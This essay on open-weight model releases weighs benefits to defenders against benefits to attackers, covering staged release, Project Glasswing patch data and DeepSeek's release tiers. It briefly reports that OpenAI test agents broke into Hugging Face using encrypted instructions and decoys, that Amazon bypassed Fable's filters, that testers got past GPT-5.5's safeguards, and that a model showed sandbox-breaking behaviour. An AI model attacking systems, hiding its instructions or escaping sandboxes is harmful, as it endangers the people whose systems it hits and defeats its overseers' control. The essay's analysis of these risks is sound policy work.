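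Better records could replace some of these assumptions. Commey suggests recording when the developer announced each model, when it offered hosted access, when it published the weights and when particular groups could use them. For Kimi K3, we know when hosted access began and when the weights came out, but not when the first small hospital or criminal gang got it running. With those dates, we could tell whom a longer wait would have delayed.

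## Does wide access help defenders more than attackers?

Supporters of open weights often argue that publishing a capable model makes everyone safer, because the people who protect networks can use the same tool as the people who attack them. This argument works only if defenders gain more from the tool than attackers do, which depends on the kind of attack. A software company can often repair a flaw within weeks and send the repair to every user over the internet, but a vaccine against a biological attack can't be delivered that way.

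Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, examined when publishing research reduces or increases misuse. OpenAI had earlier delayed releasing the larger versions of GPT-2, and critics of the delay took many of their arguments from computer security, where people who find a flaw usually publish it after warning the software's maker. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that these arguments apply to AI and explained what the arguments depend on.

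### What decides who gains more

Publication helps attackers little if they would have got the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from one another, and the same is true for defenders. But Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ask what the whole field ought to decide, rather than justify publishing on the grounds that another group will soon publish the same thing. An analysis of marginal risk does take the other group's publication into account, so the two methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same release.

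Attackers and defenders also have to be able to use what is released. The people who gain most are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves, a range of ability that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". They note that published weights especially help people who could not afford to train the model.

Finally, learning about an attack helps defenders only if a good defence exists and they can put it in place at a reasonable cost. A company can fix a flaw in its own website in an afternoon. But when a researcher showed in 2003 how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, the only complete remedy was to replace the locks in each affected building.

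### Software flaws

Shevlane and Dafoe think that publishing software flaws often favours defence, at least if the software's maker gets a warning first. Attackers are fairly likely to find a given flaw even if nobody publishes it, because programs contain a constant supply of flaws and finding one is usually easier than making a scientific discovery. Defenders can make good use of a report because the maker knows the code and can change it. The repair, called a patch, often takes only weeks to write and removes the flaw completely, and many programs install it automatically.

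Publishing a model that finds software flaws lets both attackers and defenders search for flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. When someone publishes a single flaw, by contrast, the maker learns exactly what to repair. Defenders who use the model have to repair every flaw an attacker might find, because missing even one may be enough for an attack to succeed. Whether they gain more from the model than attackers do depends on how quickly they can turn its findings into installed patches.

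### Biology

Fewer attackers would get dangerous biological knowledge on their own than would find software flaws. A state weapons programme might work out how to make a pathogen more infectious, but most people who want to cause an epidemic could not. A model that helped them do so would therefore add more to what attackers can do than another tool for finding software flaws would. These people would still need materials, equipment and laboratory skill, which limits how many could use the help.

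In biology, the defenders are mostly vaccine makers, public health agencies and university laboratories. They already have much of the expertise, and a provider could check who they are and give them hosted access. Publishing the weights therefore helps them less than it helps thousands of small software teams.

The largest difference is in how hard it is to develop and deploy a defence. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that there is still no vaccine against HIV. Publication could help if researchers can develop a treatment in a reasonable time, but the treatment still has to be tested, manufactured and given to patients. Knowing how to make a weapon may also be little help in stopping it. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of nuclear research, where knowing how to design a centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

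### The letter and Amodei's reply

The dispute became public in July 2026, after Kimi K3 came close to the best American models and reports spread that American officials might restrict Chinese open models. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the industry's open letter, opposes such limits. It had 235 company signatories by early August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

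The signatories accept that developers cannot control weights after release and that altered versions are hard to trace. They argue that attackers will use advanced AI in any case, so defenders need comparably capable models to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. With open weights, many teams can look for weaknesses at once. They add that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, since these models can also be breached or misused.

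The letter contains no data. It relies on an analogy to open-source software, based on the view that such software proved more secure because outsiders could inspect it. Shevlane and Dafoe had questioned this analogy six years earlier. When an outsider finds a mistake in open-source code, a programmer can usually rewrite the faulty lines. Nobody can read a model's weights the way programmers read code, and developers have no equally reliable fix for a jailbreak.

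Replying for Anthropic, Amodei agreed with much of the letter, including its points about competition and customers' control. He disagreed that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. In biology, for example, he worried that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. He cited Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up COVID-19 vaccines.

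The vaccine example is good evidence that defence is slow. Regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccines within about a year of the outbreak, but manufacturing and distributing them took much longer. But Amodei gave no evidence that a model can make the attack quick, and he described this as a worry about future models. His example also doesn't address the letter's main claim about defence, which is about cyberattacks.

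He wants mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to settle such questions. Tests can measure how much a model helps an attacker under set conditions, but not how soon a hospital will install a patch, so they can measure only part of the balance between attack and defense.

Both sides have money at stake. The signatories include NVIDIA and Hugging Face, which gain when more people run open models, and CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products. Anthropic's closed models compete with open ones. Amodei acknowledged that a ban on American companies' use of open models would protect firms like his from competition, but said this had never been his goal and that he opposed such a ban. His testing rule could still favour Anthropic, because a model might pass when hosted with filters but fail when offered as a download.

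### The Hugging Face investigation

The best-known case for the letter's side comes from Hugging Face, one of its signatories. Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses language models to separate serious warnings from routine ones, helped detect a break-in by OpenAI's test agents in July 2026. Staff then had to work out what the agents had done. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attackers' log contained more than 17,000 events, some of them decoys.

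Hugging Face first sent this material to leading commercial models through their APIs. The log was full of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of the work.

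Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, Z.ai's open model, on its own servers. The model helped staff reconstruct the order of events, list the passwords and keys that the agents had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model there also kept the attack data, and the credentials in it, inside the company.

A later, longer reconstruction covered about 17,600 actions in some 6,280 groups. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's finding that open models, particularly GLM-5.2, deciphered most of the instructions the agents had encrypted.

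In *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, Forlini (2026) quotes Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, whose business depends on open models, as saying that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers and that open source is the fastest way to give them to everyone. David Sacks, a former adviser to President Trump on AI, argued that American companies had no reason to limit their models on tasks that Chinese models do "without issue". But a model that handles malicious code for anyone who asks will also handle it for attackers. Hugging Face was more cautious in its own disclosure, recommending that before an attack, defenders choose and check a model they can run themselves. It also said that the case was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

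The case shows that safeguards can block urgent defensive work and that an open model can do some of that work instead. It doesn't show how often this happens, or how much time defenders lost to the refusals. Hugging Face also had unusual advantages that a small hospital would probably lack, since its staff know open models well and it has servers to run them on.

The work also didn't require the newest model, since GLM-5.2 was some months behind the best closed models at hacking. The case therefore supports keeping a capable open model available to defenders, but it is much weaker evidence for publishing each new frontier model immediately. The attack is also weak evidence about open weights, because the agents that carried it out ran on models whose weights OpenAI had never published. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals for the test.

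### Would vetted access have been enough?

A trusted-access programme might have prevented some of these refusals. Anthropic already had one in July, but it covered only Opus and Sonnet models, not Fable. It is unclear whether Hugging Face had applied. OpenAI (2026) added Hugging Face to its own programme only after the incident.

Applying for approval during an attack might have worked. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved within three hours, though this is only one person's experience. Approval might not have solved the whole problem. PromptArmor, a security company, notes that researchers with relaxed safeguards have reported further blocks. It also notes that some providers log requests, which can contain passwords and customers' data during an investigation.

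Anthropic widened the programme on 6 October, and it now includes Mythos models. The *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists incident response and malware analysis among the uses allowed in its lowest tier, which even individual researchers can apply for. Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days. It warns that approved users may still get some refusals, and it normally requires them to let it keep their data.

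Two days is too long for a company in the middle of an attack, so a defender would need approval in advance. A company with approval could probably do much of what Hugging Face did, but it would normally have to let Anthropic keep the stolen credentials in its logs. Anthropic can also withdraw access at its discretion. An open model on the defender's own machines avoids both problems.

Access also depends on whom the provider considers a defender. In *What security leaders should take from the Fable 5 Release*, Box complains that Anthropic's early definition was too narrow because it left out companies that hold other businesses' data and people who maintain open-source software. Box signed the July letter and would have benefited from a wider definition. The October rules address much of its complaint.

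### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Most of the measured evidence on defence comes from Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. After a month, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model in the Firefox version two releases earlier.

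Anthropic also used Mythos to search more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical severity. Anthropic and outside security firms checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,587 were real, but only 1,094 were as serious as the model had rated them. By late May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them.

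The number of patches has grown since then, but the number of unpatched flaws has grown faster. Openwall (2026), a site that hosts a security mailing list, preserved the May figures for flaws of every severity, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November ones.

| Flaws reported to open-source projects | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
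| Known to have a patch | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Not known to have a patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over these 23 weeks, Anthropic reported about 150 flaws a week and learned of about 23 patches. It says it may miss patches that maintainers don't announce, and some of the reports are wrong, so the last row probably overstates the number of real, unpatched flaws.

Outsiders have found problems in the data. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared Anthropic's public dashboard with its detailed list after about five months. The dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, but the list contained only 202, along with 245 findings that Anthropic had withdrawn. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software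 flaws. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) also objected that Anthropic had withheld the details needed to check its claims.

These criticisms reduce the count of serious flaws but support the finding that repair is slower than discovery. Anthropic says several maintainers cannot keep up and that some have asked it to report flaws more slowly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) notes that volunteers or nonprofit foundations often run widely used open-source projects and may lack staff. Anthropic has promised $35 million in credits for using Claude to help such projects. The credits can pay for automated work on patches, but not for an experienced person to check them.

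Companies with their own programmers do better than open-source projects at patching flaws. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security service used Opus 4.7, a generally available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes the difference mainly to companies' ability to fix their own code without waiting for volunteers. Access to the best model seems to matter less than having people who can fix the flaws it finds.

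### Time to patch and time to exploit

Attackers can use a flaw from the day they have a working attack until the day users install the patch:

Days of exposure = days until defenders find the flaw + days to write the patch + days to install it − days until attackers have a working attack

If the result is negative, defenders finish first and there is no exposure.

Anthropic says that writing a patch for a serious flaw takes two weeks on average. Most of the reported flaws had no patch when it published that figure, so the average presumably covers only finished patches and understates the usual wait. Anthropic also says that models like Mythos greatly reduce the time attackers need, but it doesn't give that time in days.

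An invented example shows why faster discovery can hurt defenders even when both sides get the same model. Suppose that, without AI, defenders take 200 days to find a flaw, 14 to write the patch and 30 to install it, while attackers need 220 days to prepare an attack. Users are exposed for 24 days. With AI, defenders find the flaw in 5 days and attackers are ready in 10. Writing and installing the patch still take 44 days, so the exposure rises to 39 days. If automatic updates cut installation to two days, the exposure falls to 11.

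The rise may be temporary. Programmers can use the same models to catch flaws before releasing their software, and each patch removes a flaw for good once users install it. Anthropic expects software to become much safer eventually, but it sees danger in the period when people find flaws quickly and repair them slowly. It also warned in May that publishing a model like Mythos without strong safeguards would soon make it far cheaper for almost anyone to exploit flawed software. This warning supports Amodei's doubts about cyber defence better than anything in his reply to the letter.

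All of these figures come from hosted models, so they show that AI can help defenders find and fix flaws, but not that defenders need the weights. Claude Security now uses Mythos 5 to search customers' code and gives them a list of flaws and suggested patches, without letting them send other requests to the model. This gives defenders much of the benefit while making it harder for an attacker to ask for an exploit. So far, Anthropic offers it only to customers on its Enterprise plans.

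### Where wide access favours defence

Wide access to flaw-finding models probably favours defenders over time when a well-staffed company maintains the software and updates it automatically. The company can search its code for flaws, fix them and send the patch to nearly all users within days. Attackers are likely to gain more at first when a project depends on a few volunteers or when owners rarely update their machines. These defenders need more staff and easier updates more than they need access to model weights.

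Incident response is a stronger case for open weights than the search for new flaws. An investigator handles secret data, can't wait for approval and may not need the best model. Because the attack has already happened, the model is useful even if nobody can write a patch that day.

Wide access to a model that could substantially help someone make a biological weapon would probably favour attackers. OpenAI's worst-case test did not find this capability in gpt-oss. Models without it can still be useful to biologists, and this risk is not a reason to withhold them.

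Defenders also gain little from wide access to tools for impersonation. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used AI to fake a chief executive's voice on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which nobody would want to give up. Software that detects fake voices could help, but someone would have to monitor ordinary calls and deal with the false alarms. Attackers can also use a published detector to pick out the fakes it misses. The researchers who built Grover, a model that writes fake news, found that articles which had passed its detector were harder to catch afterwards. The imbalance is greater for sexual images, because a woman whose classmates make fake nude pictures of her can't protect herself by downloading the same generator.

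## Can releasing in stages buy useful time?

Many defenders need time to write and install patches more than they need a better model. Staged release is one way to give them that time. The developer starts with a small model, a few chosen users or a channel it controls, and widens access later. Meanwhile, it can watch for misuse and keep the option to withdraw the model. The earlier example of hosting for a year showed that this option can be worth a lot. Outsiders can use the delay to prepare only if the early stages give them something to work with and nobody leaks the model or publishes an equally good one first.

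### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, and held back its larger versions. The company feared that people would use them to write fake news, impersonate others by email and automate abuse on social media, as Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. OpenAI released the model in four sizes over nine months.

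| Stage in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published around the same time |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | The first paper on GPT-2 |
| May | 355 million | Samples of text from all four sizes, and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | A technical report and a model agreement for sharing models with researchers |
| November | 1.5 billion | A better detector |

Between stages, OpenAI's staff watched online forums for plans to misuse GPT-2. The company also gave four research groups early access, some under a legal agreement that ruled out commercial use. Researchers at Cornell University studied whether readers believed the model's text, and a group at the University of Texas studied how well software could detect it. The University of Oregon group looked for bias. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned the model on extremist writing and found that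 it could produce consistent propaganda.

OpenAI reported in August that in an early Cornell experiment, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked the better GPT-2 samples. The Cornell researchers later replaced that person with a script that removed obvious failures, and readers gave the 355-million-parameter version an average credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the largest 6.91. The last increase in size added only 0.19 points, which OpenAI gave as a reason to publish the largest model. Staging by size works best when used this way, because the developer can compare each new model with one that people already have. But the scores measure only how credible readers found a single article, and a propagandist might care more about how cheaply he could produce thousands.

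Detecting machine-written text was harder. OpenAI's simplest detector correctly classified 88% of samples when the machine-written ones came from the smallest model, but only 74% when they came from the largest. Guessing would get 50%. The final detector reached about 95% for the largest model. OpenAI thought a system in real use might need at least 99.9%. If one article in 100 is machine-written and a detector correctly classifies about 95% of both human-written and machine-written articles, only about 16% of the articles it flags will be machine-written.

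OpenAI published samples of the largest model's text in May, so researchers could work on detectors six months before they could download the model. This was probably the most useful result of the delay for defenders. Solaiman and colleagues detected the text better by training a different model, which could not write articles at all, than by using the model itself. This weakens an argument that the makers of Grover, the fake-news model, gave for publishing such models, which was that the best detector of a model's text is the model itself.

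The academic reaction to OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2 was mostly hostile. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) summarised the complaints, which were that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had withheld it for publicity. Anima Anandkumar, a research director at NVIDIA, called the approach counterproductive. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's staff replied that they were not highly confident that good uses would outnumber bad ones. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) notes that many researchers also disliked being unable to check OpenAI's work. People in AI policy were more favourable, because they wanted developers to practise caution before a more dangerous model arrived.

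The critics were probably right about GPT-2. By November, OpenAI had found people discussing misuse but no strong evidence that anyone had attempted it. But it could not see what governments or private criminal groups were doing, and it had known much less in February. When a delay has few downsides, a harmless outcome does not show that the delay was a mistake.

Outsiders replicated GPT-2 before OpenAI had finished releasing it. By August, the company had spoken to more than five groups that had done so. One student in Munich planned to publish his copy but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Two master's students at Brown University with no experience of language models rebuilt the 1.5-billion-parameter version, using about $50,000 worth of computing that Google provided, and published the weights before OpenAI did. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported in *OpenGPT-2*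 that their copy predicted text about as well as the original on most of the datasets they tried.

Other developers had also released larger models by November. OpenAI still kept to its timetable to give the field an example of a complete staged release. The final weeks of waiting gave no protection against anyone who could download the students' copy.

### LLaMA and the leaking download

OpenAI kept the larger GPT-2 files within its own control or that of a few partners. By contrast, Meta sent LLaMA to every researcher whose application it approved in 2023, and the weights leaked within a week, Brammer reported. Anyone could then use the model, including people Meta would have turned down.

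A gated download becomes less secure with every person the developer approves, even if nearly all of them are honest, because one leak is enough to defeat the restriction. Suppose each recipient has a 0.5% chance of passing the file on. With 50 recipients, the chance of at least one leak is 22%, and with 500 it is 92%.

The leak also left very little time for study. Solaiman estimates that substantial research on a model's effects on society takes at least several weeks, and sometimes years.

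### Mythos Preview

When Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to the partners in Project Glasswing in April 2026, it had more evidence of danger than OpenAI had in 2019. In a test on 50 known flaws in Firefox, Mythos Preview produced a working attack in 181 of 250 attempts, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 produced two. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) notes that Anthropic ran the test itself, with some of the browser's defences removed, and that nobody has independently repeated it. Anthropic also used the model to gain full control of a computer through a known flaw in Linux, in under a day and for less than $2,000. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026), an independent developer, accepted the case for holding the model back.

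Anthropic chose the early users itself. Its *Claude Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners, and says more than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use. Most of these organisations were obvious choices, since billions of people rely on their software. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to Claude, and a developer has good reason to pick friendly early users. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) had suggested that a neutral board should choose them, partly so that auditors would not fear losing access if they published unflattering results.

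In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, subject to its security requirements. For most of them, it thought a major attack could affect over 100 million people. Anthropic acknowledged in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that the first group had included too few organisations from power, water, healthcare and communications. New members from these industries had therefore waited eight weeks longer than Apple. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

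Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced tools, and it had admitted perhaps one in a thousand of them. That fraction understates how many people the programme could protect, because a patch from Apple or Linux protects everyone who installs it. But those patches don't help a hospital whose own programmers wrote the faulty software.

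CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that the chosen organisations found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and that Anthropic found another 5,500 in its own search of open-source software. By October, over 9,300 patches had been made, or about one for every 14 flaws, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*. Anthropic thinks its partners' true total is at least five times higher, because only 33 organisations supplied data. Outsiders can't check either number. Some benefits were unrelated to patches. For example, Anthropic says the model helped one bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

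The open-source results look worse. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 possible flaws on Anthropic's detailed list in November, with only 217 marked as fixed, 15 more than in September. These figures understate the share of reported flaws that were fixed, because Anthropic had reported only about 5,000 flaws to maintainers and knew of 629 patches, many of them missing from the list. Some maintainers also had good reason not to write a patch. The team behind curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports and rated another six as minor.

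VulnCheck also found that attackers had used only two of the 442 published flaws it attributes to Anthropic. Its analyst takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. The low count could equally mean that the head start worked, since maintainers often publish a flaw only once they have a patch. The record of GPT-2 is ambiguous in the same way, because when little harm follows a delay, we can't easily tell whether the delay prevented harm or the risk was small anyway.

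### Fable, Mythos and Astra

Anthropic released the next version with two levels of safeguards, as Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for selected partners. A week before the June release, the company had said that it did not yet have safeguards strong enough for a general release of this kind. After Amazon bypassed Fable's filters, a government order cut off access to both models, so the selected defenders lost at least two weeks of their head start.

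Version 5.2 followed in November. Fable's filters block most biology research and tasks such as writing attack code, and an older Claude model answers the blocked requests. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early tests. Anthropic says the safeguards are just as strong.

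To use Mythos, security workers apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, whose lowest tier accepts individual researchers. The middle tier allows authorised attacks on a client's systems and accepts only organisations that prove their identity and use phishing-resistant logins. The top tier is for testing power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks, and Anthropic and the American government jointly vet its members. A separate programme covers the life sciences.

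A freelance security tester can't join the middle tier alone, and a foreign power company presumably needs the American government's approval to join the top one. How much they lose without access depends on the task. In Anthropic's test on 1,829 published flaws, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% and Opus 5.5, which anyone can buy, found 81.3% with its safeguards off, a difference of about 150 flaws. The difference may be larger for unpublished flaws. One security firm told Anthropic that every other leading model it tried had missed one in six of the confirmed flaws that Mythos found. Large customers can get some of this benefit without joining the programme by having Mythos scan their code through Claude Security.

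OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capability in its own safety framework. It limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026). The generally released version refuses advanced cyber requests, so defenders outside the group get the same refusals as attackers. OpenAI has said it plans to widen access through a programme called Daybreak.

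These arrangements can continue indefinitely, because neither company has published the weights. Z.ai, by contrast, published GLM-5.3's weights in August after a two-week delay, which gave defenders a head start with a fixed end. Ding and Anderson report that Z.ai also warned organisations about flaws in their systems before publishing the weights.

### The chance that a head start works

A head start helps only if defenders finish their work before attackers get the same capability. Commey calculates the chance of this for what he calls a defender-first window. Let *μ* (mu) be the yearly rate at which the selected defenders put protection in place, so that they need 1/*μ* years on average. As before, *λ* is the rate at which skilled adversaries find a substitute. The window lasts *τ* (tau) years and ends with public release. If the two waiting times are independent and follow exponential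 distributions, then:

Chance of success = *μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − *e*^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*))

The fraction is the chance that defenders finish before adversaries if the window never closes. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

In Commey's pessimistic example, defenders need two years on average (*μ* = 0.5) and adversaries need three months (*λ* = 4). A one-year window then succeeds about 11% of the time. With his baseline values, defenders need just under five months on average and adversaries need almost 13 months, and the same window succeeds about 70% of the time.

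| Length of window | Slow defenders, fast adversaries (*μ* = 0.5, *λ* = 4) | Baseline (*μ* = 2.5, *λ* = 0.95) | Baseline with defenders twice as fast (*μ* = 5, *λ* = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 2% | 9% | 17% |
| 3 months | 8% | 42% | 65% |
| 1 year | 11% | 70% | 84% |
| 2 years | 11% | 72% | 84% |

Extending a window beyond a year adds little to the chance of success. At the baseline rates, a second year adds two percentage points, while doubling the speed of deployment adds 14. For a very short window, the chance of success is roughly *μ* × *τ*, so doubling its length helps about as much as doubling the defenders' speed. Z.ai's two weeks would give only a 9% chance at the baseline rates, although warning organisations directly may have led them to act faster.

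Anthropic's figures suggest that open-source maintainers patch flaws much more slowly than in Commey's baseline. Between late May and early November, Anthropic learned of 532 new patches, while roughly 3,000 reported flaws were waiting for a patch at any one time. That is about 0.4 patches per waiting flaw per year. At that rate, with Commey's baseline adversaries, a one-year window would succeed about 22% of the time for any one flaw. The true patch rate may be higher, since Anthropic's count is incomplete, but users also have to install each patch.

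Commey's formula leaves out leaks. If the weights escape after a week, as LLaMA's did, the window is a week long whatever the developer had planned, and the baseline chance of finishing in time falls below 5%. The formula also describes a single typical defender. If 200 organisations each have a 70% chance of finishing in time, about 60 will still be exposed, and an attacker can look for those.

The adversaries' rate may also be higher than the baseline. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, another strong hacking model, came out in the same month as Mythos Preview. The UK AI Security Institute's experts got past GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours, so an attacker with similar skill would not have had to wait for published weights.

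### Comparison with the embargo on software flaws

Security researchers already use this kind of delay for single flaws. Someone who finds a flaw customarily tells the software's maker and waits 90 days before publishing the details. If a patch is ready sooner, they wait about 45 days after that, so users have time to install it. Commey notes that this has the same structure as a defender-first window. In both cases, defenders are trying to finish before attackers reach the same point on their own.

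But by the time the researcher publishes a flaw, most users have already patched it for good. Publishing a model's weights gives attackers a tool that can keep finding other flaws, including some in software that nobody has written yet, so defenders have to keep searching and repairing after the window ends.

Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead says that each round of work on Firefox with a new Claude model has left fewer and subtler flaws to find. Yet Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the results of Mythos 5.1. Fixing every flaw one model can find gives real protection against attackers with that model, but much less against attackers with its successor.

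An embargo on a software flaw also needs far fewer people to act, because the researcher has to tell only the software's maker. Before a model's release, every organisation with software worth attacking is a potential defender, and most of them will not be among the users selected for early access. The 90-day limit also puts pressure on a maker who might otherwise ignore the report, whereas a date for publishing weights puts no such pressure on a company that has never had access to the model and doesn't know what flaws the model would find.

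Commey therefore recommends tying the end of a window to results instead of a date. The developer would publish once defenders had tested patches, covered important open-source software and helped organisations that could not manage alone. A developer could then not count a year in which little happened as preparation. But meeting these conditions could take a very long time, given how many of Anthropic's open-source reports still have no patch. Meanwhile, a rival might publish a comparable model, as the two students at Brown did while OpenAI was still waiting to release the last version of GPT-2.

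## How do developers and governments choose the channel?

DeepSeek is known for releasing model weights that anyone can download, but on 3 December 2026 it published rules for deciding when to withhold them. The company writes that it must usually decide through which channel and on what conditions to release a model, and rarely whether to release it at all, according to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026). It has not yet used the rules to withhold any particular model's weights. By the next day the document was gone from DeepSeek's website, though users had saved copies, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026). It is unclear whether DeepSeek has withdrawn the policy or only removed the file.

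### DeepSeek's three tiers

The fullest account of the 12-page document comes from 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, an article for a Chinese technology site. DeepSeek looks at four areas of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, loss of human control, and harmful manipulation, by which it means persuading or deceiving large numbers of people, or a few people who make very important decisions. In each area, its testers ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards in a given channel reduce the risk enough.

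DeepSeek judges hosting a model and publishing its weights separately, because the answer to the last question can differ between the two. Permission to offer a model through the website or API doesn't include permission to publish its weights. Before publishing a model, DeepSeek also has to test it without the filters that run on its own servers.

DeepSeek then places the model in one of three tiers by comparing it with other companies' models. It does this separately for each area of risk instead of using an overall ranking (TechNode, *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights*, 2026).

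| Tier | The model's ability in one risk area | What DeepSeek has to do before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Carry out its routine evaluation |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Carry out a red-line analysis, apply its safeguards strictly, test the model without guardrails, consider a staged release and get its ethics committee's approval |
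| L3 | At or above the frontier | Carry out a red-line analysis and document a sufficient safety margin |

A red line is an outcome the company regards as unacceptable. In a red-line analysis, staff consider where people would run the model, who might misuse it and what it would enable them to do. DeepSeek took this method, with five red lines across the four areas, from a general framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. For an L2 model, DeepSeek also has to favour safeguards that still work after publication, such as filtering the training data.

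DeepSeek won't release a model at any tier if the remaining risk is unacceptable. It can pause the release, substitute another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

### An imaginary model

Suppose DeepSeek has finished a model and given it a score out of 100 in each area.

| Risk area | New model | Strongest open model | Frontier | Tier |
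|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 72 | 65 | 80 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological weapons | 50 | 55 | 70 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 58 | 60 | 66 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 40 | 45 | 60 | L1 |

Anyone who downloads the weights gets all the model's abilities at once, so the strictest tier that any ability reaches presumably applies to the weights as a whole. DeepSeek therefore has to treat them as L2 because of the model's hacking ability, even though the other three results were L1.

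DeepSeek can probably start hosting the model fairly soon. The hosted version is also L2, and 程 describes the committee's approval as a condition for L2 models in general. But the committee can take into account the filters, logs and account bans that DeepSeek controls.

To assess a release of the weights, testers switch off the filters and give the model a simulated attack with 20 steps. It completes 12 and gets stuck. If the red line is a model that lets an amateur break into a power company, the committee might reasonably conclude that this model falls short of it by some margin. But an expert could do the thirteenth step and hand the work back to the model, so the margin is much smaller for a skilled group. The committee could approve the release, host the model for some months before releasing the weights, or ask for a version with weaker hacking skills.

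Suppose DeepSeek improves the model and its hacking score rises to 82, above the frontier score of 80. The weights are then L3, and DeepSeek may not publish them unless its analysis documents a sufficient margin. It could still host the model, because the ban at L3 applies only to weights.

It is difficult to decide how large the margin has to be. According to Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, DeepSeek says its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and an international discussion that has only begun. Two competent reviewers could look at the same 12 completed steps and disagree about whether to publish.

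### Thresholds that move with rivals' releases

The imaginary model's tier can change even if the model doesn't. If a rival publishes an open model that scores 75 for hacking, DeepSeek's first version, which scores 72, drops from L2 to L1 and then needs only a routine evaluation.

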